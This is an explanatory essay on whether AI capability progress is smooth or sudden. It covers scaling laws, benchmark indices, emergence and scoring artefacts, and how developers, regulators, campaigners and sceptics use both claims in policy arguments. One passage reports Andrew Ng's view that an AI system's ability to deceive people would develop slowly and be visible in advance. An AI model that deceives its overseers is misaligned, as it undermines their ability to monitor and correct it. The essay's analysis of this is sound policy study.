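# Predictable Progress or Sudden Jumps: How AI Policy Arguments Use Both, and What the Evidence Supports

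## What does it mean to call AI progress predictable?

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions of how capable AI systems will become, and by when. Most now concern large language models, neural networks that learn from text and produce text. Some measurements of these models improve along curves so regular that developers use them to plan expensive training runs, but results on other measurements have surprised the developers. People arguing about AI policy rely on both facts, often without stating which measurement they mean.

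### Building and measuring a language model

A language model consists of parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training has two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the words so far. Post-training is everything after that, including reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good outputs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, though bigger pretraining runs still help.

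Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind presented in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

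Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Each token is scored by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of one half scores 0.69, and a probability of one tenth scores 2.3. The loss is the average score over a large sample of text, and lower is better. It never reaches zero, because the preceding text does not fully determine the next token.

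People choose models for what they can do, which researchers measure with benchmarks rather than loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each benchmark is useful for only a limited time. As Ho, Denain and colleagues point out, it can't distinguish a bad model from an extremely bad one if both score 0%, or a good model from an extremely good one if both score 100%.

A capability index gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one number per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, draws on 41 of them. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and Epoch AI relates them by an S-shaped curve:

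expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes with capability around that point. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### The scaling law

The case for predictability starts from a formula. A scaling law gives loss, or another score, as a function of compute, model size or data. In the version that uses compute alone, it reads:

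L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute. A sets the size of the loss that compute can remove, and the exponent a sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows.

If, for example, E = 1, A = 100 and a = 0.1, then at 10²⁰ FLOP the reducible part of the loss is 100 × 10⁻² = 1, and the total loss is 2. Each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79.

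| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible part | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.00 | 2.00 | |
| 10²¹ | 0.79 | 1.79 | 0.21 |
| 10²² | 0.63 | 1.63 | 0.16 |
| 10²³ | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.10 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.32 | 1.32 | 0.08 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by a smaller amount. But a developer who has measured the first three rows can predict the rest before training the larger models. OpenAI used this kind of extrapolation to forecast GPT-4's final loss.

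Real fits look much like the invented one. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens and fitted L(C) = 1.030 + 60.894·C^(−0.084), where C is compute. With that exponent, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 18% of the reducible loss. They held back the largest model as a test, and the version of their law that lets model size and data interact predicted that model's losses with a typical error of 0.0056.

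The smoothness depends on how thoroughly researchers search for good training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied how many combinations of settings, such as learning rate, they tried at each model size. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. So the law describes the best achievable run at each scale, and a carelessly tuned run will fall short of it.

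The exponent is also less certain than the curve. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (Jha, Onuţu and colleagues, 2026) fitted the compute-only formula directly to the best runs in the OpenEuroLLM collection and got an exponent of about 0.15, which would mean a 30% cut per tenfold rise in compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that, for one family of models, leaving out E changes the exponent nearly twofold. Two curves can agree across all the measured points and still diverge a few orders of magnitude beyond them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

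The AI industry made an early mistake by following one smooth scaling curve when a better one was available for the same money. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that developers with more compute should mostly spend it on larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow together. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts earlier flagship models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 at only one or two.

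### Five things a forecast can be about

"AI progress is predictable" can be a claim about inputs, loss, average benchmark performance, one specific ability, or effects in the world. Each claim needs its own evidence, because each step along this list introduces new factors.

Inputs are the compute and money that go into training. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. These trends have been steady, but they can change because they depend on investment decisions and factory output rather than on any law of learning. For example, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects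 this source of growth to end around 2027, when runs reach about nine months and extending them further stops making economic sense, though developers could compensate by using more chips. The leading laboratories' compute has also been growing faster than the world's total stock of AI compute, which Epoch AI notes cannot continue once they hold most of that stock.

A scaling law predicts loss from compute, so a forecaster who has the law right can still get the year wrong by misjudging how fast compute will grow. Under the round-number law above, if compute grows fivefold each year, the reducible loss falls by about 15% a year; if it grows 2.5-fold, the loss falls by about 9%. The law may also fail outside the range where it has been checked. Ajroldi and colleagues found that theirs held over roughly one order of magnitude and left open whether it holds much further.

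Average benchmark performance usually improves as loss falls, but the link is tight only when the pretraining data stay fixed. Under that condition, according to earlier work cited by Lourie and colleagues, models with the same loss have the same abilities. Developers change their data all the time. They also change post-training, which can raise scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute.

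*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of openly available models to estimate, for six benchmarks, the score that the best post-trained models reach at a given amount of pretraining compute. Each estimate was a boundary that 98% of models should score at or below, and the paper tested these boundaries on models released later. On four benchmarks, the share of later models at or below the boundary was within two percentage points of 98%. That is a fairly good record for predicting scores from compute, but on difficult competition mathematics, where post-training methods were improving fastest, later models kept scoring above the boundary.

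A specific ability is even harder to predict than an average score, mostly because an average can hide how individual tasks change. Suppose an average covers 100 tasks, and each task flips from complete failure to complete success at its own level of compute, with the levels evenly spaced. The average rises one point at a time, in a nearly straight line, even though every task jumps. Someone who can forecast that the average will reach 41 next month still does not know which task will be the forty-first to succeed. Real tasks vary more than this, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes some that improve steadily, some that plateau and some that get worse with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined published data and found a close fit to a simple linear scaling law in only 39% of cases.

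Scores on a single benchmark can jump even when the index rises steadily. As the ECI rises from 140 to 150, the expected score on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, rises from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles where scores climb more steeply with the index, it rises from 25% to 72%.

The last object of prediction is AI's effect on the world, such as jobs lost, diseases cured or attacks carried out. An explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that these effects may be even harder to predict than benchmark results. Its example is a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours writing plans for biological attacks. Others then scored the plans to see whether the model had helped, and it did not seem to have. An easy measurement that changes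 smoothly with scale might show in advance when models would start to help, but the explainer warns that developing one would not be straightforward. Bengio and colleagues, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of benchmark results alone to reliably predict usefulness or risk.

### *Predictability and Surprise*

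*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), written by staff of the AI developer Anthropic, was an early and influential statement that the same models have a "paradoxical combination" of predictable loss and unpredictable specific capabilities. It calls the predictable part smooth general capability scaling, meaning that loss falls predictably with scale and that this fall goes along, on average, with better performance on many tasks. It calls the unpredictable part abrupt specific capability scaling. The paper compares the two to seasons and weather, because seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on any one day.

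They gave three examples of abruptness:

- **Arithmetic.** Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version managed 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%.
- **Language understanding.** On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects on which guessing earns 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%. The full model, at 280 billion, scored 60%.
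- **Programming.** The share of programs written by a family of Google models that solved the problem set went from 6% to 13% as size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude.

The examples are not equally strong. The Gopher comparison shows a large rise, but the models differ nearly fifty-fold in size, so it doesn't show how sudden the rise was. The programming score doubled, but rose by only seven percentage points. Addition is the most striking of the three, although marking a sum wrong for a single wrong digit can make steady improvement look like a jump. The authors' impression, which they labelled anecdotal, was that abrupt jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare.

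"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also describes a different kind of surprise. In one experiment, language models were asked to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a use the paper explicitly opposes. Accuracy rose with model size to 63%, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial tool for the purpose. When the prompt included race, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants at 2.21 times the rate for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The paper argues that an ability can go unnoticed until somebody tests for it. This can happen even if the ability grew gradually, and a better scaling curve would not have prevented it.

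The policy argument depends on both predictability and surprise. Predictable returns "de-risk" investment because a company can estimate what a larger model will cost and roughly how much its general performance will improve, so more companies build larger models. Specific abilities remain hard to foresee, and the danger is that these companies deploy systems without knowing everything the systems can do. Ganguli and colleagues expected many more developers of ever-larger models within a few years. They recommended five responses: giving academic researchers more computing power, improving red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), trying out new governance structures and government interventions, building better evaluation tools, and studying abrupt jumps systematically.

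### Level jumps and changes of slope

Ganguli and colleagues compared models of different sizes. Many later disputes are instead about whether the best available models have departed from their earlier trend over calendar time. A departure can be either a level jump, which is a one-off rise above the trend before the old rate of progress resumes, or a change of slope, which is a lasting change in that rate.

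Imagine an index that stands at 100 and gains 6 points a year. In the third year something happens, and the index gains 14.

| Year | Old trend | Level jump | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| 2 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 3 | 118 | 126 | 126 |
| 4 | 124 | 132 | 140 |
| 5 | 130 | 138 | 154 |

Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for models without that training is 6 points a year.

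At the end of year 3 the two right-hand columns are identical, so no analysis of the index alone could distinguish a level jump from a change of slope. But the two need different corrections. After a level jump, a forecaster who expected 6 points a year stays 8 points too low, so adding 8 once corrects the forecast. After a change of slope, the same forecaster is 8 points too low in year 3, 16 in year 4 and 24 in year 5.

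## Who calls progress predictable, who calls it surprising, and what are they arguing for?

People who describe AI progress in public are usually trying to justify something, such as an investment, a law, a delayed release or a decision to wait. Developers, regulators, campaigners and sceptics have each relied on smooth trends in some arguments and on surprises in others. Whether someone calls progress predictable or surprising is a poor guide to what they are arguing for.

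### Developers

Developers rely on predictability most directly when they spend money on larger models. Scaling laws can help them forecast a model's loss, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but not its sales. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 the computing for one frontier training run cost about $500 million, and projections for the next generation ran from $1 billion to $10 billion. Meta had announced plans to spend $65 billion on computing infrastructure, and OpenAI $500 billion. They call investments on this scale "a bet on uncertain returns", partly because many businesses were struggling to adopt AI successfully.

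Google DeepMind also relies on predictability in its safety planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company plans to avoid severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), focusing on systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps while inputs such as compute and research effort rise gradually. This lets the company test its safety methods on each generation of models and correct them before the next, and prepare for the abilities that the next few increases in scale might bring while leaving more powerful systems for later. Shah and colleagues think they would very likely have missed some major problem if one step led from current chatbots to a system that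 made all human economic activity obsolete.

Shah and colleagues also find it plausible that AI systems will automate research and set off a runaway feedback loop. This is compatible with their view of progress as continuous, because they tie continuity to inputs, not to calendar time. A tenfold increase in research effort might take a month instead of several years, and each increase could still bring only a modest gain in ability, though people would have less time to react to it. They also argue that severe harms call for precaution, because developers must prepare for them before anyone has clear evidence of the dangerous capability.

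Anthropic has used a surprising jump in capabilities to justify holding a model back. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores and another leap in cyber capabilities. The model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic therefore gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work instead of releasing it generally. The company's voluntary safety policy did not require this restriction.

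Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic's argument relies on steady progress. To find out whether AI was now accelerating research enough to compress two years of progress into one, the company compared the recent rate of improvement on its internal capability index, the AECI, with the earlier rate. It argued that its past trend was "steady enough that a meaningful departure from the trend should be detectable". The recent rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where Anthropic placed the break. Anthropic concluded that AI had not accelerated research that much, mainly because staff who used the model every day did not find it close to replacing senior researchers. It attributed the faster improvement to human research and kept most of the details confidential.

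Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company must deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do. The think tank Centre for Future Generations quotes him in *AI governance challenges part 1* to argue that regulators should not rely on capability tests alone. It recommends adding safeguards such as liability rules and controls on computing hardware. It also points out that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", defined the word "distribute". This was a glitch, so it is better evidence that developers' tests miss things than that abilities arrive suddenly. The think tank accepts that large models mostly improve gradually as they grow, with occasional sharp and unexpected gains.

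### Regulators

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class. In *Recital 111* (AI Act Service Desk), part of the act's preamble, EU legislators call training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". They want thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and of the systemic risk that comes with them. But they accept that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market.

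The legislators did not expect compute alone to always identify the right models. They wanted regulators to adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and to supplement it with benchmarks. They also let the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Compute has a practical advantage regardless of how well it predicts ability, because developers can predict how much compute they will use. Training a large model takes considerable planning, and developers allocate the compute in advance, according to *Recital 112*, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site. A provider can therefore know beforehand that a model will cross the legal threshold, and it has two weeks from when it knows to notify the EU's AI Office.

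The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose working-group chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, goes further. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the act. Those who sign it recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, broadly the idea that incomplete scientific evidence is not a reason to delay protection, and conclude from it that they should extrapolate current trends in research and adoption when identifying risks. They also commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions and uncertainties.

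Governments also rely on the *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no specific policy recommendations. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. As evidence of predictable progress, the report cites a steady trend in software engineering. The length of task that AI agents complete with 80% success had reached about 30 minutes and was doubling roughly every seven months. If the trend continued, the report projected, agents would complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. By December 2026, models often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so the smooth projection looks, if anything, too slow.

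Bengio and colleagues then warn that "Specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily." Their example is that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. The example concerns prompting more than scale, but it still matters for regulation because someone can discover a better prompt after a model has passed its tests. The report also presents four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD considers all four plausible, and Bengio and colleagues cite this uncertainty to argue for contingency planning.

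### Campaigners and sceptics

The best-known appeal to surprise is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wrote that developers were building minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control", and they wanted to step back from "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". They also quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models, and said that this point had come.

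Their proposal still depended on some predictability. Laboratories can avoid training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" only if they can tell in advance which systems those would be. The signatories could consistently believe that a model's scale predicts its overall power but not its particular abilities, but the letter does not make that distinction.

The Center for AI Policy's *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* (2024) argues for legislation on the opposite grounds, that progress is predictable. The advocacy group wrote that simple formulas can "accurately estimate exactly how much performance you'll get for a larger investment". It credited a 10,000-fold increase in resources for the progress from GPT-2, which sometimes managed a few coherent sentences, to GPT-4. Another 10,000-fold increase, it argued, should produce a model that can imitate excellent machine-learning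 researchers and so speed up its own development. If scaling slowed, the group expected superintelligence most likely in the mid-2030s instead of 2027 or 2028. It concluded that Congress should pass safety legislation immediately.

Scaling laws support only the first step of that argument. They relate resources to error rates, and we can't predict from a lower error rate when a model will be able to do research. The Center for AI Policy may be right about where progress is heading, but it needs other evidence to show that models will gain this ability, and when.

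Some sceptics use predictability to argue for calm. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps in ability were a "mirage" created by harsh scoring rules. The Stanford HAI news article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) presents the finding as an answer to the worry in the pause letter, and quotes Schaeffer saying that if AGI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

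In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng applies the same finding to deception. Ng describes two small children whose attempt to mislead their father at hide-and-seek was obvious, and argues that an AI system's ability to deceive would also develop slowly. "I'm sure we will see it coming from far away", Ng writes, adding that people would have "plenty of time" to stop it. As Ng acknowledges, this holds only if people keep testing and monitoring their systems. It also depends on how fast compute is growing, because an ability that grows gradually with every increase in compute can still go from harmless to dangerous in a few months if those increases come quickly.

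Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a cautious view of regulation from the opposite premise. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), as quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), rejects attempts to put a probability on AGI risk: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." According to that paper, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should stay noncommittal and not act on speculative estimates.

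| | Used to argue for new rules or a pause | Used to argue against alarm or early commitments |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress is predictable** | Center for AI Policy: much more capable systems are on the way, so legislate now | Ng: abilities grow gradually, so there will be time to respond |
| **Progress is unpredictable** | Future of Life Institute: nobody can foresee what larger models will do, so pause | Narayanan and Kapoor: nobody can estimate the risk, so stay noncommittal |

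Claims that progress has stopped are also forecasts, and people can make them just as confidently. In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of an AI startup, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Center for AI Policy objected that Sutskever gave no numbers, and that a company with less money than its rivals benefits if people believe that clever methods matter more than spending. The request for numbers was reasonable, though the group's own dates for superintelligence deserve the same scrutiny. Sutskever's claim was also narrower than some readers may have assumed, because post-training could keep improving models even if pretraining had plateaued.

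### When do two statements contradict each other?

Two statements about AI progress genuinely contradict each other only if all three of these questions have the answer yes:

1. **Are they about the same quantity?** Training compute, loss, average scores and a particular ability can all behave differently.
2. **Do they cover the same time span?** Anthropic can call its past trend steady and its newest model a leap.
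3. **Do they claim the same degree of certainty?** A developer following the EU's Code of Practice can admit that it cannot fully assess a risk and still offer a wide range of dates for when that risk might grow.

The two statements from Bengio and colleagues are consistent because one concerns overall performance and the other concerns specific capabilities. Average performance can improve smoothly even if performance on some individual tasks jumps. Both statements are hedged and cover the years to 2030.

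The two campaign groups contradict each other about whether scale can be used to predict what the next models will do, and at most one of them can be right. The Center for AI Policy begins with error rates, but its conclusion is about a particular ability, doing the work of top researchers, which is the kind of thing the pause letter's signatories thought nobody could predict. Both groups are discussing the successors to GPT-4, and neither hedges much. The Center for AI Policy calls the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 a "logical and predictable consequence" of scaling and expects more of the same. Neither organisation is being hypocritical, because neither wrote the other's text, but a legislator who accepted both arguments would hold incompatible beliefs in support of the same bill.

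Each group could remove the conflict by claiming less. The Center for AI Policy could apply its formulas only to loss and average performance, but then it could no longer firmly expect automated researchers. The Future of Life Institute could say that some specific abilities are hard to predict, which would mean its phrase "no one" is too strong.

Sceptics have a similar conflict. Ng is confident that AI-initiated doomsday will remain science fiction, which amounts to giving it a very low probability, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can meaningfully estimate such a probability. A politician who cited all three against regulation would face the same problem as the legislator who accepted both campaigns.

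Anthropic nearly contradicts itself within a single document. In its summary of findings, it describes examining trends for acceleration as "highly noisy and backward-looking", but in its section on the index, it relies on the trend being steady enough to reveal a departure. Both passages concern the same quantity over the same period. The most likely way to reconcile them is that the older points form a steady line while the newest is uncertain, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. But an uncertain final point also makes a departure harder to establish, so Anthropic's confidence in the method seems somewhat too high.

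### Preparing for a jump without predicting one

People who use both descriptions have a good defence, which is that preparing for a jump does not require predicting one. Hospitals keep backup generators without forecasting the date of the next power cut. A rule is worth having if

p × L > c

where p is the probability of a dangerous jump, L is the harm the rule would prevent if the jump happened, and c is the cost of the rule. Suppose that a testing programme costs $10 million a year and would prevent $10 billion of harm. It pays for itself if the chance of a jump is above 0.1% a year. A person could think a jump very unlikely, expect smooth progress and still support the programme.

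Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, offers a practical version of this defence. Leicht recommends giving regulators the expertise, access and tools to follow the field, because these would be useful whether progress is smooth, stalls or speeds up. Leicht is particularly worried about a stall, because political interest in regulation may fade while computing power keeps getting cheaper and more businesses come to rely on AI. When progress resumes, developers can draw on the cheaper compute and wider business use at once. Leicht argues that if current language models had first appeared when compute was a hundred times more cost-efficient, capabilities would have advanced much faster and governments would have had much less time to assess the risks.

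The advice also applies to campaigners. Leicht warns that those who extrapolate confidently will lose credibility if progress slows, even if the risks they described are real.

Used loosely, the defence can justify any rule. If the harm in the example is $10 trillion instead of $10 billion, the programme pays for itself when the chance of a jump is one in a million. No existing evidence about AI progress could show that the chance is lower than that, so an advocate who is free to choose the size of the harm can always make the calculation favour the rule. An opponent can do the same by imagining unforeseen benefits. If larger models might unexpectedly cure diseases, then a pause might forgo enormous benefits, and the evidence doesn't affect that argument either.

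Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, find a related weakness in the claim that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as models grow. They argue that the claim that loss falls along a power law is falsifiable, because the loss could stop falling. But they call the general claim that unpredictable abilities will emerge "an empty check that yields no empirical cash", because it names no ability and no date, so no result can count against it. If five years passed without a jump, its supporters could say that one was still to come.

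The criticism does not apply to every claim of surprise. Others can check a claim that a stated method, applied to a stated set of small models, will fail to predict a larger model's score on a particular test. Predictions of smooth progress can be just as vague. Ng does not say how much warning would count as "plenty of time", so it is hard to know what would prove the prediction wrong.

In its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute proposed a precautionary rule without a workable test. It wanted laboratories to use the pause to develop protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If nobody can predict what the systems will do, it is hard to see how any protocol could meet that standard, or how governments would know when to end the pause.

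Precaution is therefore a strong argument for measures whose burden is small compared with a plausible harm, and for measures that would be useful even without a jump. Anyone proposing something more burdensome needs at least a rough estimate of how likely a jump is, and should be able to name evidence that would lead them to drop the proposal.

### How much evidence should come before action?

In 2024 this became a dispute about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understood how much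 risk AI adds beyond that of other computer systems.

Casper and colleagues answer that demanding too much evidence before acting can prevent people from collecting it. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure. Past experience is also weak evidence about a kind of failure that has not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation.

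The comparison with tobacco is a reason to check who is asking for delay, but it does not show that the request is wrong. In 2024, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues report that five of them had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. The researchers should have disclosed these affiliations, but their argument might still be sound. Sutskever's commercial interests, which the Center for AI Policy remarked on, likewise do not show that he is wrong.

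More usefully, Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because registration and reporting would produce the missing evidence.

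They defend compute thresholds on the same grounds. They agree with critics that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, which matters a great deal if crossing a threshold makes a model illegal to deploy. But if the developer only has to register the model, a mistake mainly leads to some unnecessary paperwork. In the inequality above, c is then low, so supporters do not need to establish a high p.

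This position is closer to that of Bommasani and colleagues than the argument between them suggests. Bommasani and colleagues asked for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy, but they also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. The two groups still disagree, mostly about what governments should do. Casper and colleagues want the law to require such measures now, and complain that the other article gives regulators no particular role in them.

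Casper and colleagues also respond to the worry that process rules will lead to stricter ones. They argue that if this happens, it will be because policymakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy should work. The line between process and substantive regulation is not always clear. Registering a model is clearly process and a six-month ban on training is clearly substantive, but an independent risk assessment could be either. If the developer can release the model during the assessment, the rule mainly produces information. If the developer has to wait for a satisfactory result, the assessor can block the release, and justifying the rule takes the kind of evidence that Casper and colleagues would ask for with substantive regulation.

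## Can a scoring rule make smooth progress look like a jump?

A score depends on how answers are marked as well as on the answers themselves, and some ways of marking can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. This matters when interpreting the best-known evidence that AI abilities arrive suddenly, a set of graphs from 2022. Each graph shows a family of models in which all but the largest one or two fail at a task.

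### Abilities that small models seem to lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argue that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They plotted scores against training compute for five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Typically, scores stay at the level of random guessing and then rise sharply as compute increases.

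Ganguli and colleagues had already used two of Wei and colleagues' examples, GPT-3's three-digit addition and Gopher's results on the MMLU exam. Wei and colleagues added that LaMDA scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 10²³ FLOP.

A third example shows how flat scores can mislead experts. In the Word in Context test, a model reads two sentences and decides whether a word has the same meaning in both. Guessing earns 50%, and neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla reliably did better at any size. In its GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM using 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. PaLM kept GPT-3's one-directional design and scored well above chance.

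The amount of compute at which an ability appears can vary between models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance, while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

They also raised the scoring problem themselves, noting that giving credit for a long answer only when it is entirely right may hide gradual improvement. They checked six of their BIG-Bench tasks and found that small models' loss on the correct answers was falling even while the models scored near chance. But they did not think this explained why the scores eventually rose, or allowed anyone to predict when they would.

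### Fifty tokens in a row

Suppose a correct answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match marking gives one point if every token is right and nothing otherwise. The expected score is then:

accuracy = p × p × … × p = p^L

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

ln(accuracy) = L × ln(p) = −L × (loss per token)

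The last step holds because the loss on each token is −ln(p). So if the loss falls smoothly, the logarithm of accuracy rises just as smoothly. For an answer of 50 tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy | ln(accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 5 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 2.5 | 8% | −2.6 |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 1 | 36% | −1.0 |
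| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 61% | −0.5 |

Accuracy barely changes as the model goes from five mistakes per answer to two and a half, then rises sharply as it eliminates the next two. On the logarithmic scale, the largest improvement in the table is the first one, when accuracy has barely changed.

The formula also limits how sharp a jump the scoring rule can produce. For accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%, the loss per token has to fall about 22-fold, whatever the length of the answer. The increase in compute this takes, measured on a log scale, is the task's transition width. If loss is proportional to C^(−a), where C is compute, a longer answer moves the whole rise to larger models without making it any narrower. An answer of L tokens needs L^(1/a) times the compute that a single token needs to reach the same accuracy. With a = 0.5, that is 2,500 times as much for 50 tokens. *Finite Certificates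 for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) proves a similar result for answers with several fields that must all be right.

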